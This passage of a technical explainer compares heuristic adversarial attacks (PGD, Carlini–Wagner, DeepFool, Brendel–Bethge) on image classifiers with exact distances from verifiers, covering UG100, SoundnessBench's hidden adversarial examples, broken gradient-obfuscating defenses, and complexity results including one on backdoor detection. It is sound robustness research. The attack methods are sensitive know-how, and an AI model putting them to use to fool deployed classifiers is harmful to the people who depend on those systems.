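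The two-neuron network from the first section has the score h₁ + h₂ − 2, which is −1 at the input (0, 1). Only the first neuron is active, so the gradient of the score is (1, 1) and PGD raises both inputs. With an L∞ radius of 0.5 and a step size of 0.2, the first step leads to (0.2, 1.2), where the score is −0.6, and the second to (0.4, 1.4), where it is −0.2. The third would lead to (0.6, 1.6), which is outside the radius, so PGD moves the point back to (0.5, 1.5), where the score is 0 and the answer flips. In this case, PGD has found the nearest adversarial example.

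PGD searches within a given radius, so estimating the distance to the decision boundary takes several runs. Marro and Lombardi first reduce the radius step by step, then use binary search to narrow down the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds.

The Carlini–Wagner attack needs no radius. It looks for an input x′ that minimizes

d(x, x′) + c·g(x′)

where d is the distance from the original input x, and g measures how far the network is from giving the answer the attacker wants. In the two-neuron network, g is the amount by which the score falls short of 0. Starting from (0, 1), an L2 distance of 1/√2 is enough to remove a shortfall of 1. If c is below about 0.71, moving costs more than it gains and the attack stays where it is. If c is larger, crossing the boundary pays off. The right value of c differs from input to input, so the attack tries a series of values.

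DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear. It computes the score and gradient at the current point, uses the distance formula for linear classifiers to jump to where the boundary would be, and repeats this if the answer hasn't changed. The jump can miss the nearest part of the boundary. At (0.1, 0.2) the score is −1.7 and the gradient is again (1, 1), so DeepFool jumps to (0.95, 1.05), at L2 distance 1.20. The network's answer there is "yes", so the attack stops. But the answer is also "yes" at (1, 0.2), which is only 0.9 from the starting point.

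DeepFool overshoots by a third because the second neuron is inactive at the starting point and doesn't affect the gradient. The neuron would become active if the attack crossed the diagonal x₁ = x₂, but it moves parallel to that diagonal. PGD with small L2 steps ends at the same point.

The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an input that the network already misclassifies, often one far from the original input, and follows the decision boundary toward the original. If it starts at (1, 0.6), it slides along the line x₁ = 1 to (1, 0.2), the nearest adversarial example. If it starts at (0.8, 1.2) and takes small steps, it gets stuck at (0.95, 1.05). Different attacks get stuck in different places, so running several and keeping the nearest result helps.

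### Ninety targeted attacks with proven distances

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared the distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack with the exact minimum. They trained a small MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and about 20,000 weights, and a second version with adversarial training. They attacked each of ten test images once for every wrong digit, which gives 90 targeted attacks per network and norm. Starting from the adversarial example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, they used Reluplex in a binary search for nearer ones until they had located the minimum distance to within 0.001.

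| Network | Norm | Reluplex finished | Mean distance, Carlini–Wagner | Mean distance, exact | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The third row includes only six attacks, which is too few to draw a conclusion. In the first row, the search precision of 0.001 is almost 3% of the mean distance, so the real gap may be slightly larger.

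Individual results were sometimes much worse than the averages. In many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30 or 40% closer than the one the attack found. When the attack did badly on an image for one wrong target digit, it often did badly for the others too, because the gradient at the image initially led away from the nearest adversarial example.

Carlini and colleagues also found that the attack reached the nearest example if they first moved the image a small step toward it. Random steps did not help much. The two-neuron network behaves the same way. A small step from (0.1, 0.2) toward (1, 0.2) crosses the diagonal to (0.25, 0.2), where both neurons are active and the gradient points straight at (1, 0.2). But an attacker doesn't know the right direction in advance.

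Adversarial training did not make the attack less accurate. On the 35 L∞ attacks that Reluplex finished for both networks, it improved on the attack's distance by an average of 12.3% for the ordinary network and 11.2% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training raised the mean exact distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, so it made the network more robust rather than just making close adversarial examples harder for the attack to find. In 7 of the 35 cases, though, the nearest adversarial example was closer after adversarial training.

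### The UG100 experiment

Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison and published the results as UG100, a dataset covering 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. For each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained three network designs in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the stability penalty and pruning of Xiao and colleagues. The resulting nine networks per image set have between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters.

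They ran seven heuristic attacks on every image: the fast gradient method, PGD, the closely related basic iterative method, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool, Brendel–Bethge, and uniform random noise. For each image, they took the L∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example found by any of the seven and compared it with the exact distance from MIPVerify, the solver-based attack from the previous section.

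The attacks use two groups of settings. The "strong" settings allow thousands of steps per attack, while the faster "balanced" settings allow 100 or 200 for most attacks.

| | MNIST, strong | MNIST, balanced | CIFAR-10, strong | CIFAR-10, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean overestimate of the distance | 4.09% | 4.65% | 2.21% | 2.04% |
| Images with an error below 1/255 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
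| R² | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

On most images, the distance found by the fast attacks was within one brightness level of the exact distance. One brightness level is the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can show. R² measures how well a straight line relates the attacks' distances to the exact ones, and a value of 1 means a perfect fit. The R² values were high, so the overestimate is fairly predictable, and a defense that uses these attacks to estimate distances can largely correct for it.

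With the strong settings, the error ranged from 0.26% for a CIFAR-10 network trained for stability to 8.76% for an adversarially trained MNIST network. On that MNIST network, fewer than half of the images had an error below 1/255.

A small overestimate can matter when testing a network at one fixed radius. If an attack overestimates the boundary distance by 4% and the radius is 0.1, it misses adversarial examples on images whose true distance is between about 0.096 and 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues observed such misses when they compared PGD with MIPVerify, an exact method. MIPVerify succeeded on every image where PGD did and on some others, and PGD missed a larger share of images at larger radii.

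### Single attacks are much less accurate

None of the seven attacks was nearly as accurate as the whole pool. The table below gives the mean overestimates with the strong settings.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Fast gradient method | 44.4% | 31.8% |
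| Uniform noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| All seven together | 4.1% | 2.2% |

DeepFool was the best single attack on CIFAR-10 but only fifth on MNIST. The basic iterative method found no adversarial example for about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images.

An attack with a poor average can still improve the pool, because only its best results count. With the balanced settings, Brendel–Bethge alone overestimated CIFAR-10 distances by 51%, but leaving it out raised the pool's error from 2.04% to 4.08%. Leaving out the fast gradient method and uniform noise made almost no difference. On MNIST with the strong settings, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and Brendel–Bethge together had an error of 4.71%, nearly as low as the error with all seven attacks.

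More computation did not always help. Brendel–Bethge was ten times less accurate on CIFAR-10 with the strong settings than with the balanced ones, which also use a larger step size. *AttackBench* (2024), which ranks gradient attacks by how close they come to the optimum with a limited number of model calls, reports that implementation problems prevent many attacks from finding better solutions or running at all. Testing a network with one attack and one group of settings may therefore overestimate its robustness by far more than testing it with the pool would.

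### The cost of an exact answer

The main UG100 study took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, or roughly five years on a single processor core. The balanced attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer with a six-core processor and a mid-range graphics card. There are 4,510 images with nine networks each, which makes 40,590 combinations. This gives a rough cost per combination:

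- main study: 45,000 core-hours / 40,590 ≈ 1.1 core-hours
- balanced attacks: 28,800 seconds / 40,590 ≈ 0.7 seconds

The ratio between these figures is only a rough guide because the hardware was different. Eight hours on six cores is 48 core-hours, about 900 times less than the main study's 45,000, but this ignores the work of the graphics card. The main study's total also includes test runs and the strong heuristic attacks. Marro and Lombardi spent roughly three months searching by hand for good attack settings, which the eight hours do not include.

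The exact attack also relied on the heuristic ones. MIPVerify runs faster when given an upper limit for the distance, so Marro and Lombardi gave it the distance the pool had found plus 5%. If rounding errors kept the solver from finding an adversarial example within that limit, they tried larger margins. Each of these first runs could take up to two minutes. If the solution wasn't yet optimal, they followed with a main run of up to two hours.

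### Images and networks missing from the comparison

On average across the nine networks, MIPVerify could not prove its answer optimal for 11.95% of the MNIST images and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 images. Marro and Lombardi excluded these cases because they had no exact distance to compare against. They had already removed every image on which the solver crashed for at least one network.

Heuristic attacks may do worst on the images for which the solver did not finish. For one CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the solver finished on only 56.32% of the images, and on those images the strong attacks overestimated the distance by an average of 1.44%. If the error were 10% on the rest, the average error for all images would be 5.2%.

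MIPVerify finished on every image for all three networks of the smallest CIFAR-10 design. The strong attacks overestimated the distance on these networks by 2.11%, 3.10% and 2.35%, and this small error cannot come from leaving out images that the solver failed to finish. But the networks have only 1,922 parameters each, and they classify fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The choice of networks introduces another bias. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for designs and training settings that balanced accuracy against MIPVerify's ability to finish. The study therefore covers networks that are unusually easy for an exact attack, and heuristic attacks might come less close to the exact answer on harder networks.

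### Comparison with the worst-case bound

Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio better than about ln n for networks with n neurons. For the largest UG100 design, which has 1,800 ReLUs, ln n is about 7.5. On the three networks with that design, the strong attacks were off by an average factor of at most 1.044.

UG100 uses L∞, but the logarithmic bound is for L1. The only L1 measurements come from Carlini and colleagues. Their network has fewer than 100 hidden neurons, so ln n is at most 4.6, while the attack's average error on the adversarially trained version was about 6%. The worst case is harder for L∞, where fast attacks are not guaranteed to come within any constant factor of the exact answer.

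These measurements are compatible with the theorems. The logarithmic bound is asymptotic and may not apply to networks this small. More importantly, the UG100 figures are averages over photographs and handwritten digits, not guarantees. An attack could be off by a factor of 7 on a few networks that do not arise in training and still be within 4% on the networks tested.

### Larger networks

On larger networks, exact distances usually can't be computed, so researchers compare the upper bound from an attack with the lower bound from a verifier. If the two are close, both must be accurate, but if they are far apart, either bound could be inaccurate.

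Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, searched for both bounds with complete verifiers, which also return adversarial examples. They tested many radii per image, with a one-hour limit per test. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, they used α,β-CROWN and radii in steps of 1/255.

| Seven-layer network, 1,024 neurons per hidden layer | Images with no result at any radius | Mean gap between the bounds, in brightness levels |
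|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ordinary training | 0% | 2.6 |
| GTSRB, adversarial training with PGD | 0% | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 29.8% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with PGD | 61.7% | 5.9 |

The smallest possible gap is one level. A gap of 7.4 levels is almost as large as the radius of 8/255 used in the adversarial training, so it leaves the true distance very uncertain. It does not show that attacks are inaccurate on such networks, because for 85% of the images in the second row, the verifier ran out of time or memory at one or more radii inside the gap. The upper bounds also came from the verifier, and a pool of separate attacks might have found nearer examples.

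Improvements in verifiers provide indirect evidence about attacks. If an attack fails on an image that a verifier can't certify, and a better verifier later certifies it, the attack failed because the image had no adversarial example to find. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports such progress for L2. On small MNIST networks, its method certified nearly all the images on which PGD had failed. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it certified more than three times as many images as two earlier verifiers, β-CROWN and BICCOS. So at least one of the earlier verifiers had failed to certify most of these images, even though none of them had an adversarial example for PGD to find.

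*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports similar progress on a harder CIFAR-10 network, where attacks show that at most 62% of the images can be robust. Its verifier certified 9% more images than α,β-CROWN with a limit of 2,000 seconds. Loose lower bounds also caused much of the gap for the largest networks in *SDP-CROWN* (2025), and calculating them more tightly brought them significantly closer to the PGD results.

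The clearest results come from networks trained for verification. For the CIFAR-10 student network of Melis and colleagues, the verifier certified about 95% of the images on which AutoAttack failed at radius 2/255, so those images have no adversarial examples within that radius.

### Networks trained to mislead attacks

A network can also be trained to make heuristic attacks fail badly. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained such networks in *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers for false certificates. For half of the inputs in a synthetic dataset, they picked a random point within the L∞ radius and a random wrong class. One part of the training objective made the network assign that class to the point, but only by a small margin, because a large margin made the point easier for gradient attacks to find. The other part was adversarial training, which removed the adversarial examples that attacks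 could find.

The two parts conflict, and training against only the latest attack tended to undo earlier progress. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the results of several recent attacks and trained against all of them. They then discarded every planted example that a stronger attack could still find. This left 206 hidden adversarial examples in 26 networks, some of which use activations other than ReLU.

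The hidden examples exposed bugs in three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. In UG100, no heuristic attack found an adversarial example closer than the distance MIPVerify had reported as optimal, so there is no sign of such bugs in MIPVerify. But on networks like those in SoundnessBench, a standard attack can miss an adversarial example within the radius. The attacks' small errors in UG100 therefore depend on how the networks were trained, and a defender cannot assume similarly small errors on an arbitrary ReLU network.

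## Why fast attacks succeed despite the proofs

Fast attacks succeed because the proofs concern worst-case networks, which attackers rarely encounter. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time attack fails on some pairs of a network and an input, but these pairs may be extremely rare and may differ from one attack to another.

An attacker can also succeed without the kind of algorithm the theorems rule out, which finds an adversarial example whenever one exists or always finds one within some factor of the nearest one's distance. In practice, the attacker has one network to fool, can often choose among many inputs, and can use any adversarial example within the radius. If the nearest one is at distance 0.02 and the radius is 0.03, an attack that finds one 40% farther away still succeeds.

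### What a defender would need to prove

To rely on computational hardness, a defender would need a training method that produces accurate networks on which every efficient attack fails for most inputs that have adversarial examples. The attacks would have to fail even if the attacker knows the training method and the finished weights.

NP-hardness doesn't guarantee a single network that resists every fast attack, because it allows a different hard network for each attack. A defender has to deploy a network first, and the attacker can then choose the attack. The defender therefore needs average-case hardness, meaning that any fast attack will probably fail on a randomly chosen image and a network trained from a random start.

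Even the usual definition of average-case hardness is too weak to support a defense. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006), in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, call a problem tractable on average if fast algorithms can make the error probability on random instances smaller than 1/p(n), for any polynomial p and all large enough instance lengths n. A problem is therefore intractable in this sense if every fast algorithm errs on at least 1% of instances, even though an attack that fails on only 1% of images is very effective.

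Cryptographers have met the same difficulty. A cryptosystem designed by Even and Yacobi is NP-hard to break, where breaking it means decrypting messages under every possible key. Lempel then showed how to break it for most keys.

Bogdanov and Trevisan also give a simpler example. A function takes a formula and an assignment, and returns the formula together with a 1 if the assignment satisfies it and a 0 otherwise. Inverting the function means finding an assignment that gives the same output. This is NP-hard in the worst case, because an output with a 1 requires a satisfying assignment. But a random assignment satisfies 100 random 3-SAT clauses with a probability of about 1 in 630,000, so a random output almost always contains a 0, and nearly any assignment inverts it.

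### A barrier to deriving average-case hardness from NP-hardness

One could try to prove average-case hardness with a new kind of reduction. It would turn a 3-SAT formula into several networks that resemble those the training method typically produces, run the attack on each, and use the results to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. An attack that succeeds on most trained networks could then be used to decide the satisfiability of every 3-SAT formula.

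Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that such a reduction would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level if it generates all the networks before receiving any results. The hierarchy's levels start with NP and Σ₂ᴾ, and each higher level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for all". Most theorists believe that every level is larger than the one below, so this kind of reduction is very unlikely to exist. The theorem covers every distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample from, including the distribution of networks produced by any efficient training method.

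The proof shows that the reduction would provide short evidence that a formula is unsatisfiable. Feigenbaum and Fortnow had already shown this in 1993 for reductions whose networks follow the same distribution for every formula. Suppose the reduction uses three networks, each with an input to attack. A checker runs it 10,000 times with fresh random choices and sends all 30,000 networks to a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover must supply an adversarial example for every network it says has one, so it can lie only by saying that a network has none when it does.

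If the checker knows that 40% of such networks have adversarial examples, it should receive about 12,000 examples, give or take a few hundred, and it detects if many more are missing. A prover that hides only a few hundred spoils at most that many of the 10,000 runs, so most runs still give the right answer about the formula. Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the argument to reductions whose networks depend on the formula.

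The theorem does not show that trained networks are easy to attack, and it does not rule out reductions that choose each network after seeing the results for earlier ones. It also does not apply to Soltanalian's reduction for noisy weights, because the networks there come from the formula, not from one fixed training method. Lattice-based cryptography derives average-case hardness from worst-case hardness, but it starts from problems that lie in both NP and coNP and are therefore unlikely to be NP-hard.

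A similar barrier makes it hard to prove that learning is NP-hard, but Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, got around it for learners with little data. For each formula, they constructed a function whose values encode a satisfying assignment. A learner with enough labeled examples can read off the assignment, while one with few examples has to solve the formula. This idea doesn't obviously help against attackers, because the hardness comes from limiting the data, and an attacker who has the network's weights can evaluate the network on as many inputs as time allows.

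### SAT solvers and the same gap

The satisfiability problem shows that the worst case can be much harder than the usual case. SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with a million variables that come from checking chip designs and software, but random 3-SAT formulas with several hundred variables can be too hard for them if there are about 4.3 clauses per variable. A formula's structure affects its difficulty more than its size does, and NP-hardness does not imply anything about which structures occur in practice.

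Only the satisfiable formulas matter to an attacker, and they can be much easier than the others. The 2026 verification competition described by Ladner and colleagues included 100 small 3-SAT networks, 50 from satisfiable formulas and 50 from unsatisfiable ones. Three programs, ACT, NNV and n2v, found an adversarial example in all the satisfiable cases but certified at most one of the unsatisfiable cases. Part of the difference may come from the formulas, since random formulas with few clauses are more often satisfiable and easier to solve.

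### Linear classifiers with many inputs

Ordinary classifiers have many inputs, and this alone can bring adversarial examples close. The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier with score w·x + b. A change δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. For any norm, the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, is the largest value of w·δ among all changes δ of size 1. A change of size r can therefore move the score by at most r‖w‖\*, and the best direction achieves this. The distance to the decision boundary is then

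|w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*

L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are duals of each other. This is why the section on network size uses a different divisor for each of the three norms.

Now suppose b = 0 and w points in a random direction. The L2 distance is then ‖x‖ times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and x. If we rotate the coordinates so that x lies along the first axis, this cosine is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square is 1/d on average. The typical distance is therefore

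‖x‖ / √d

This typical distance is 3.6% of the norm of an MNIST image (d = 784), 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), and 0.26% for the photographs that VGG16 classifies (d = 150,528). A random direction gives a tenth of the typical distance or less only about 8% of the time.

If the values in a CIFAR-10 image are around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image's norm is about 28 and the distance to the boundary is about 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over all 3,072 values, alters each by 0.009, or 2.3 brightness levels out of 255.

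The distance to an adversarial example is small because the score is a sum of many terms with different signs, which mostly cancel. The attacker can push every input value in the direction that helps, so the effects add up. Changing only a few values works much less well. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) considers a linear classifier with d input values, weights of size at most 1/√d, and an example with a score of at least 1. An attacker who may change only one value must change it by at least √d to flip the classification. For d = 3,072 this is about 55, although the values only range from −1 to 1.

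The calculation gives the expected distance to the boundary when the weights w have no special relation to the input x. A trained classifier's weights aren't random, and training should increase this distance. If w points straight along x, the distance equals the norm of x.

### Random ReLU networks

The same calculation applies to random ReLU networks, as long as the boundary is close enough that few neurons turn on or off along the way. With a fixed set of active neurons and no bias terms, a ReLU network is a linear classifier whose weight vector is the gradient. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, show that if the weights are independent Gaussians, the gradient at any given input points in a uniformly random direction. The linear formula then predicts a boundary at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d from the input x. Proving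 that the boundary is there requires showing that the gradient changes little over that distance.

Suppose a network has a wide hidden layer with random weights and an input with 3,072 values, scaled so that the sums entering the neurons are typically around 1 in size. The decision boundary is then at an L2 distance of about 1 from the input. A step of that length in a typical direction changes each sum by only about 0.018, which switches fewer than 1% of the neurons on or off.

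An exact attack on the same network has to consider every direction. A step of length 1 aimed at one neuron changes its sum by about 1, so about 68% of the neurons could switch somewhere within that distance. An exact solver would need a binary variable for each of them, while a gradient attack can reach the boundary after switching very few. A network can therefore be slow to attack exactly but very easy to fool with a fast attack.

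Several theorems make the argument rigorous. Daniely and Schacham proved the first, for networks that get much narrower from layer to layer. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed that one gradient step is enough for wide networks with one hidden layer. Bartlett and colleagues extended this to deeper networks. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), Daniely and Mehalel study convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image.

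| Theorem | Random networks | Condition on widths | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | each layer much narrower than the one before | many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | at least about d(ln d)² neurons, but fewer than about e^(d^0.24) | one gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | one gradient step |
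| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, fixed depth, smooth activations | number of channels may not grow much from layer to layer | one gradient step |

In each case, the attack succeeds with high probability at an L2 distance of ‖x‖/√d, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Daniely and Mehalel exclude ReLU because its slope jumps at 0, though they conjecture that similar ideas work for it.

Researchers have also removed the width conditions. Daniely and Mehalel credit Montanari and Wu with doing so for fully connected networks in 2023. For convolutional networks, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) needs no width condition, but it proves only that adversarial examples exist, at a distance larger than ‖x‖/√d, and gives no method for finding them.

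Bubeck and colleagues found that an attacker can fool their ReLU networks without the gradient at the input. If each hidden neuron has a weight vector and an output weight of 1 or −1, the attacker can multiply each weight vector by its output weight and add up the results. A short step forward or backward along this sum flips the network's answer for most inputs. An attacker could compute the sum once and reuse it for each new input.

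Depth can make these adversarial examples disappear. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the number of layers grows like a suitable power of the input dimension, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function. It has no adversarial examples because it gives nearly every input the same answer, so it is not useful as a classifier.

The theorems describe what happens as networks grow, and practical networks can be far too small to meet their conditions. For a network with ℓ hidden layers, the proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the narrowest layer, counting the input, is at least about (Cℓ ln D)^(240ℓ) wide, where D is the largest width and C is a constant. With one hidden layer and 3,072 inputs, this is more than 10²¹⁷ even if C = 1, while the narrowest layer can be at most 3,072 wide. The proof therefore covers no network of practical size. The explanation may still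 be right for these networks, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Trained networks

In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers, and 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to distinguish even MNIST digits from odd ones. They scaled the images to a norm of 28, so that ‖x‖/√d is exactly 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units. Three units is 11% of an image's norm. The distances were larger than for a random linear classifier, but not by a large factor.

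Training can also leave part of a network random. In a network with one hidden layer, plain gradient descent changes a hidden neuron's weights only by adding multiples of training images. If a pixel is 0 in every training image, as many pixels near the edge are in MNIST, the weights on that pixel keep their random starting values. An attacker can brighten such pixels to exploit these untrained weights.

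*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that if the training data lies in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space, small changes perpendicular to that subspace can flip a trained network's answer. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large weights during training reduces the effect.

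The theorems about random weights don't describe networks after adversarial training. Bubeck and colleagues point out that training against single-step gradient attacks makes networks partly resistant to those attacks but leaves them vulnerable to multi-step attacks, and that training against multi-step attacks makes them more robust. They consider explaining this an open challenge for theory. Bartlett and colleagues also leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear around their inputs.

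The evidence that fast attacks work well on these networks comes from measurements such as UG100. Its pool of fast attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by less than 9% on average for every network. Adversarial training protects a network mainly by moving adversarial examples further away, rather than by making them computationally hard to find.

### Defenses that hide the gradient

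Some defenses make gradient attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a defender rounds both inputs of the two-neuron network to the nearest tenth before classifying them. The score is then constant on small squares, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere and PGD doesn't move from (0, 1).

The attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. The direction is then (1, 1), as it was without the defense, and leads to (0.46, 1.46). The network rounds this to (0.5, 1.5) and outputs "yes". The defense has even brought the boundary slightly closer, from an L∞ distance of 0.5 to about 0.45.

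Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this method and several others in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients being missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

A later defense, k-winners-take-all, replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to 0. Even a tiny change to the input can alter which values are largest, so the network's output jumps often and its gradient is a poor guide to the decision boundary. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around this by averaging how the output changed at many random points near the input. This gave them an estimate of the overall slope, which they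 followed to adversarial examples. They also broke twelve other defenses.

The designers of these defenses had tested them against attacks, which had failed. But average-case hardness is a claim about every efficient attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet, so a failed attack is weak evidence for it, especially if the attack relies on a gradient that the defense has made useless.

### Networks with planted adversarial examples

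The 26 networks in SoundnessBench are harder to attack because they resist stronger attacks than a plain gradient search. Of the 260 adversarial examples planted in them, 206 remained hidden after Zhou and colleagues attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps.

The planted examples lie in very small pockets. For two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues estimated how far a planted example is from the nearest point that the network classifies correctly. The average L∞ distance was 0.00026 for one network, where the attacker's radius was 0.5, and 0.00073 for the other, where the radius was 0.2. The first network has 25 inputs, so a cube that extends 0.00026 in every direction would fill only about 10⁻⁸² of the region open to the attacker. Random search therefore has essentially no chance unless the pocket is much longer in some directions.

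Complete verifiers also missed most of these examples at first. Zhou and colleagues tested seven versions and configurations of four verifiers, with 100 seconds per problem. None of them found any of the 34 hidden examples in the networks with two convolutional layers, or any of the 20 in the vision transformers.

These networks are far from what a defender needs. Each learned only 20 random points, with 10 to 75 coordinates and random labels, so there was no pattern to help it classify new inputs accurately. Training took 5,000 passes over those points and included repeated PGD attacks. Zhou and colleagues kept the networks and data small so that more verifiers could handle them. The experiment shows that standard attacks can fail on ReLU networks that have adversarial examples, but not that an accurate image classifier could have this property for most of its inputs.

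Newer programs do much better on at least some networks of this kind. The 2026 competition included a new version of SoundnessBench with 60 problems on two ReLU networks, and some of the problems had adversarial examples designed to escape PGD. α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples in 45 of the problems, Vibecheck in 39, and PyRAT in only 7. α,β-CROWN also gave one incorrect answer, and its developers may have had an advantage because they proposed the benchmark. The two networks may be easier than the original 26, but an attacker with a public verifier could find most of the adversarial examples hidden in them.

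## Building a classifier that attacks its own inputs

To rule out adversarial examples through training, a defender must find weights for which no adversarial example exists within a given radius. Marro and Lombardi prove that, in the worst case, finding such weights is even harder than finding an adversarial example. They therefore propose Counter-Attack, a defense that attacks each input before answering, without changing the weights. No attacker can fool it with a change up to a chosen radius, even with unlimited computing power. For larger changes, its protection depends on another worst-case hardness theorem.

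### Weights that withstand every perturbation

The defender asks, "Are there weights such that, for all perturbations within the radius, the predicted class stays the same?" The complexity class Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems of the form "Is there an x such that, for all y, a condition holds?", where x and y have polynomial length and an algorithm can check the condition in polynomial time. NP is the special case without y.

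A proposed set of weights is not an NP witness, because nobody knows how to check it quickly. The checker would have to prove that no attack succeeds, which is coNP-complete. If the checker had a subroutine that could solve any NP problem in a single step, it could check the weights with one call to determine whether an adversarial example exists. Σ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that are in NP when the checker can use such a subroutine.

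Σ₂ᴾ contains both NP and coNP, and it equals NP only if NP = coNP. If P = NP, all of these classes equal P. The claim that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones therefore assumes NP ≠ coNP, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

Other questions about neural networks have the same form. For example, a backdoor is a trigger pattern that forces a particular output when added to any input, so detecting one means deciding whether some trigger works for all inputs. Wurm proved that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for ReLU networks if the trigger's values come from a fixed finite set. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, a polynomial number of robustness checks is therefore not enough to tell whether a network has such a backdoor.

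### Training for robustness on a single input

Marro and Lombardi (Theorem 3.7) consider a ReLU network with adjustable weights, an input x, a radius ε, and a polynomial-time rule for which weights are allowed. They prove that deciding whether some allowed weights give every input within ε of x the same class as x is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

The reduction starts from a formula whose variables form two groups. The question is whether one can set the first group so that no setting of the second group makes the formula true. In the following formula, a forms the first group, and p and q the second:

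(a or p or q) and (a or p or not q) and (a or not p or q) and (a or not p or not q)

If a is true, every clause is true. If a is false, each clause excludes a different one of the four combinations of p and q, so no combination satisfies the formula. The answer is therefore "yes", with a set to false.

In the network, a becomes a weight that can only be 0 or 1, while p and q become inputs. The attack starts at (½, ½) with an L∞ radius of ½, and a coordinate above ½ means true, as in the proof that attacks are NP-complete. The network puts the starting point in class 0, and puts any other input in class 1 exactly when the formula is true. If a = 1, the attacker can move to (1, 1), which is in class 1, but if a = 0, every input is in class 0, so no attack can succeed. In general, robust weights exist exactly when some setting of the first group of variables makes the formula impossible to satisfy.

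If the first group has 100 variables, the weights have 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, and checking even one of them requires ruling out every attack.

*Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings* (Marro, 2022), a thesis that preceded the article, shows that the problem stays Σ₂ᴾ-complete if the network has to be robust on a whole set of inputs, because "for all inputs in the set" and "for all perturbations" combine into a single "for all".

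### Which weights are allowed

The theorem's formal statement, Equation 5, contains a mistake. It defines a solution as weights θ′ such that *if* θ′ is allowed, then the network is robust. An "if ... then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so any forbidden weights would be a solution. In the example, a = 2 would qualify, so the answer would be "yes" for every formula. The appendix proof and the thesis instead require weights that are allowed *and* make the network robust. With this definition, the theorem is correct.

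The hardness depends on restricting which weights the defender may choose. If any weights are allowed, setting them all to 0 gives every input the same class, which makes the network perfectly robust but useless. Marro proves that training is still Σ₂ᴾ-complete with an upper limit on the loss, which should rule out this solution. However, the proof uses a loss that is 0 for all weights, so the hardness again comes entirely from the restricted weights.

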